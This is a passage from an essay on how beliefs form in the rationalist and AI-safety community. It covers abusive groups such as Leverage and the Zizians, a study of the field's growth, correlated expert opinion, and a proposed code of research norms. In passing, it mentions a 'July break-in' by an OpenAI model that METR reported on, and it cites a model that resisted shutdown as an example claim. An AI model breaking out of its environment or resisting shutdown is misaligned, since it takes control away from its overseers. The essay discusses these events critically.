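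Academics who study abusive groups often treat the beliefs as an excuse and look for the real cause in threats, isolation or lack of sleep. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that in their case the beliefs were the main cause. The staff of Leverage Research, for example, set out to develop a complete theory of the mind and began to use "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that might pass from one person to another. Some came to take the demons literally. Eventually the staff couldn't decide whose turn it was to buy groceries without working around one another's beliefs about magic.

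The Zizians are harder to study, because they have no former members to interview. Brennan is nonetheless sure that they acted on a version of decision theory they had defended for years, in which one should always escalate when threatened. That version and functional decision theory's advice to refuse blackmail both rely on the idea that a person's known policy changes how others treat them. A philosopher can defend that idea in a journal without anyone getting hurt, but the Zizians applied their version of it in dealing with a landlord and the police.

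Rationalists admire "taking ideas seriously", which means working out what follows from a belief and acting on it. They also admire "agency", the readiness to pursue a goal by unusual means. Brennan wants to keep both, since they helped rationalists see the danger of COVID-19 early, and the danger of AI. But an alternative that someone worked out last week is untested, unlike the normal way of doing things, which countless people have tried. Most people can safely hold a few foolish theories because they never act on them.

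Distrust of experts made the problem worse. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in both groups, told Brennan that some rationalists decide to work everything out for themselves, find that they can't, and end up deferring to someone else, "but not to the typical authorities". One leader exploited this by having several followers discuss his behaviour with him whenever somebody objected to it. If three told him he was wrong and the fourth agreed with him, he sent the fourth to talk to the objector.

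Fear of AI contributed too. People who believed humanity was about to die out but lacked the skills to do research attached themselves to any project that promised to help. But the same belief helped others. Mike Blume was depressed and unemployed when he joined an early rationalist house, and he got himself out of bed by thinking that the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. He now works as a programmer and donates to charity. Brennan found that groups stayed healthy when they had a task in the outside world that they could visibly fail at, and went wrong when they spent their days analysing one another.

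Work on AI risk has some of this protection because experiments and short-range forecasts can visibly fail, but forecasts of extinction have none. Brennan advises people to put less trust in longer and more abstract chains of reasoning, especially those that conclude that hurting someone is acceptable or that nothing else matters. Pinker also objected to such chains, but Brennan's advice comes from seeing what happened to people who followed them.

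None of this shows that rationalists form abusive groups unusually often. One interviewee suspected that they are no more dysfunctional than other people, only more interesting to read about. Testing this would require counting such groups among, say, churches or start-ups of similar size, and Brennan doesn't offer such a count.

### A study of how the field grew

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined the respectable part of this world, including its web forums, career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, and that recruitment and research reinforced each other. In their introduction, they imagine a computer science student who joins a club, reads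 *Superintelligence*, takes a job at an AI company and spends her evenings on the community's forums. She notices only later that the people who shaped her career also influence how politicians and journalists think about AI.

In a podcast interview, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed said the study began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to the field. Some computer science professors used his foundation's money to take a semester off from teaching and, in her view, never asked what ideology lay behind it. She also kept meeting people in effective altruist clothing who said they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. Her observation matters because people who stay for the community have a reason not to question its ideas too hard.

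The study explains how a belief spread, which doesn't settle whether it is true. Career advice, prizes and online forums would help a field grow whether or not it was sound. To show that AI safety is unusually closed, the researchers would have needed to compare it with other fields, but they write that they didn't set out to examine parallel communities such as AI ethics in depth.

Their own paper was reviewed by fellow contributors to the special issue on AI and power in which it appeared. The editors had gathered work that had trouble finding a publisher, some of which earlier reviewers had called too negative or too general. They attributed this to pressure against criticising the computing world. They may have been right, but critics of AI safety also complain about reviewers who share the author's outlook. According to the Science & Justice Research Center (2025), Ahmed was due to present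 preliminary findings from interviews with alignment researchers in May 2025. These could add the researchers' own account of how they came to their views.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points to a related problem with defining the field by catastrophe. As an example, it quotes Ahmed and colleagues' description of people in AI safety as generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". If people join a field because they already fear a catastrophe, a survey of its members will find that many of them fear one. Part of their agreement comes from who joined, and it existed before anyone had done any research.

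### What the origin of a belief can show

The genetic fallacy is treating a belief as false because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because of the experiments that followed, so the daydream no longer matters, though it would matter a great deal if it were still the only evidence.

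A warning from a bad source is usually worthless as evidence, but that doesn't make it false. Suppose a community is so fond of stories about the end of the world that it would have a 90% chance of coming to fear AI if AI were dangerous and an 80% chance if it weren't. Someone who started with a 10% credence in the danger would raise it to about 11% on learning of the community's fear. They would have reason to lower it only if the community were more likely to fear a harmless technology than a dangerous one. Marshall's concession is therefore correct, and a reader who stops trusting rationalists altogether should return to what they would have thought without them.

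The AI researcher Ben Goertzel applied an argument from origins to Coxon himself. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he complains that the press presented Coxon as a programmer frightened by his own work, when Coxon had been part of effective altruist circles before he trained a large model. The complaint has some force, because Coxon's fear would be stronger evidence that insiders see something alarming if he had arrived unworried than if he was worried from the start.

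But the profile of Coxon also describes how his views changed. He had expected governments to slow AI down if necessary, and he wasn't alarmed when safety staff began to leave OpenAI. The news of the July break-in by an OpenAI model shook him, and so did METR's report on it in August. Anyone can assess those events without knowing who funded Coxon's studies.

Shared origins matter more when people cite the number of experts who are worried. Suppose a researcher who looks into AI independently ends up worried 80% of the time if the danger is real and 20% of the time if it isn't. A reader who starts with 10% credence that the danger is real would move to 31% after learning of one worried researcher, and to 64% after learning of two. If the second researcher adopted the first one's opinion, the reader's credence stays at 31%. If there is an even chance of that, it rises to 40%.

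Much of the agreement among people who warn about AI is partly copied in this way. Transformer notes that many leading safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings as formative. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped spread Coxon's post, had urged him towards resigning. Three of Coxon's teammates at the mathematical olympiad also went to work at AI companies, and one of them, Joe Benton, left Anthropic in August with a similar warning. These people may all be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views independently.

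Agreement from outside the community is stronger evidence than agreement within it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, both expressed alarm about AI publicly in 2023. Neither came to AI through the Sequences. One of Hinton's reasons, which came from his own research, was that copies of a digital model can pool what they learn almost at once, which brains can't do. The two were not wholly independent of earlier arguments, since Bengio had publicly debated the risk with Stuart Russell in 2019. LeCun thinks the fear of extinction is nonsense, so anyone who cites Hinton and Bengio as experts should mention him too.

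The worry is also much older than the rationalists. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that the catastrophe of machines' dominance would come nearer as they became more capable. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot*, a post defending the community's record, argued that films such as *2001* and *The Terminator* had already spread the idea, and that the Pope and the United Nations might have spoken out about AI without help from effective altruists. If so, the community deserves less credit for the warning, and its faults are weaker evidence against it. But films could also be a shared source of error, so a reader who has met the idea only in fiction and on LessWrong hasn't yet heard an independent opinion.

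The community's failures matter less to readers who can check the arguments themselves. Most readers can check only some of the steps, so the community's character should affect how much they trust the rest.

### From doom back to the Sequences

One critic on LessWrong reasoned in the opposite direction, judging the Sequences by their conclusion. The critic argued that communities follow their founders closely and that Yudkowsky's p(doom) of over 99% must come from nearly everything important in the Sequences. The critic thought that figure was wrong and concluded that large parts of the essays must be wrong too. The critic blamed "negativism", a habit of teaching people to distrust their own minds, and predicted that it would make readers depressed and their groups cult-like.

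The critic assumes that the figure is wrong, which is the question in dispute. Even if it is, the inference supports much less than the critic wants. Suppose the case for doom holds only if five independent premises, each 90% likely, are all true. The probability of that is 59%. Someone who learned for certain that the conclusion was false would know that at least one premise had failed, but not which. Their credence in each premise would drop only from 90% to about 76%, so most of the premises would probably still be true.

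The premises that failed might not be in the Sequences. The lessons on mammograms and the planning fallacy imply nothing about machines, and Karnofsky accepted nearly everything he read there while rejecting the institute's case. The critic would have a stronger argument if they showed that learning to distrust one's own mind leads people to overestimate AI risk, perhaps by comparing readers who absorbed that lesson with readers who didn't. Supporters make the same mistake in reverse when they treat rapid progress in AI as proof that the Sequences teach good reasoning.

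### What the community offers in its defence

Yudkowsky warned of some of these dangers in two essays from December 2007. "Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult" argues that any group with an unusual goal will drift towards cultishness unless it makes a constant effort not to. "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs" describes how a group can become more extreme when its doubters leave. If five members put the risk of doom at 20% and five put it at 80%, the average is 50%. If three of the doubters leave, the average rises to 63%, although nobody has learned anything. Conversely, when worried employees like Coxon and Benton resign from an AI company, the remaining staff are less worried on average.

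He had also written about the genetic fallacy, and his essay contains good advice for disillusioned rationalists. It says that readers who lose faith in a source should re-examine everything they took from it, since it would be suspicious if all of it still turned out to be right.

A written warning doesn't mean that people followed it. Several of Brennan's interviewees said that the Sequences contain the raw material for a cult, because they seem to promise an art of thinking that will make readers brilliant and let them save the world. Brennan doesn't accuse Yudkowsky of wanting a cult. Yudkowsky has mostly stayed out of organising the community, spends time with people who disagree with him and discourages isolation.

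The community's habit of publishing its critics is a better defence. LessWrong hosted Karnofsky's attack on Yudkowsky's institute, the Effective Altruism Forum hosted a critique by Garfinkel, and Asterisk, which published Brennan's investigation, also ran Collier's hostile review of Yudkowsky's book. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed safety researchers about the big mistakes their community had made and told them to answer from their own worldview without deferring to others, which few cults would do.

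But publishing criticism is easier than using it. When someone posted Ahmed and colleagues' paper on LessWrong, the replies preserved with it complained that the paragraphs were too long and the main point hard to find. Readers heavily downvoted the critic of "negativism", at first without explanation, though a few later offered patient advice. Critics inside the field have suffered more. After two researchers wrote a paper calling the study of existential risk not rigorous enough, one of them reported that they had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over it, and that some people had worried that funders would turn against them.

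The most interesting defence is Scott Alexander's essay "Epistemic Learned Helplessness" (2013), which questions the virtue that Brennan later blamed for the trouble. Alexander recalls reading books of crank ancient history. Each one convinced him, then the rebuttal convinced him, and then the reply to the rebuttal did. He concluded that in a subject he didn't know, he would find a false argument about as convincing as a true one, so being convinced was hardly evidence. He thought the sensible response was to admit that he couldn't answer the argument and keep his earlier belief. He thinks most people learn to do this without noticing, and that those who never learn it are more likely to become cranks or terrorists.

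That protects people well against a charismatic leader with a theory of demons, but it also weakens the usual way of persuading the public about AI. A reader who can't fault *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but who would have been equally unable to fault a clever book on the other side, should barely change their mind. Deferring to experts won't reassure such a reader much, because AI experts disagree widely and many put the risk at 10% or more. Alexander also wants some people to keep taking strange arguments seriously, since nobody else will notice when a basic assumption is wrong. He trusts his own reasoning in most fields he knows something about, evidently including AI.

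### Rules for research

Individual caution can't replace checking by other people, and the field seems to have little such checking. Navaie's July 2026 proposal, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, begins by distinguishing between showing that an AI can do something and showing that it will never do something. A success rate of 99.9% would be excellent for most software, but the remaining 0.1% could include a catastrophe. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Navaie doesn't propose that figure for AI, where nobody has the data to calculate it, but thinks safety claims should need stronger evidence as the possible failure becomes worse and harder to reverse. Navaie also wants researchers to examine each claim as though it were false.

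Navaie tried some of the standards on ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks substantively, more than the field's critics might expect. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. The sample is small and Navaie scored it alone, but finding no such checks in ten papers would be unlikely if they were common. A 95% confidence interval for the true share of papers citing one runs from zero to about 28%. A larger study, with at least thirty papers and a second scorer, is under way.

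The proposed code has eight principles, including independent verification and a structured record of what remains uncertain. It comes with a scoring scheme that publishers, funders and laboratories could use, and with levels of disclosure for dangerous or commercially secret results. Two scorings of eight papers agreed well, with a kappa of 0.79 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This suggests that people can apply the scheme consistently, but not that it makes research more reliable. Navaie says that following the code wouldn't certify any AI as safe.

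The code overlaps with what Duncan asks for in the critique, although Navaie is a researcher and Duncan an angry outsider. If a laboratory in another country, with other funders, gets the same result, the original team's friendships matter much less. Navaie wrote the rules mainly for claims that a system is safe, but they would suit claims of danger just as well, such as a report that a model resisted being shut down. They can't settle a forecast of extinction, which no second team can replicate. It would also be awkward for one company to adopt them before the others, because opening its safety research to outsiders would expose weaknesses that its rivals could keep hidden.
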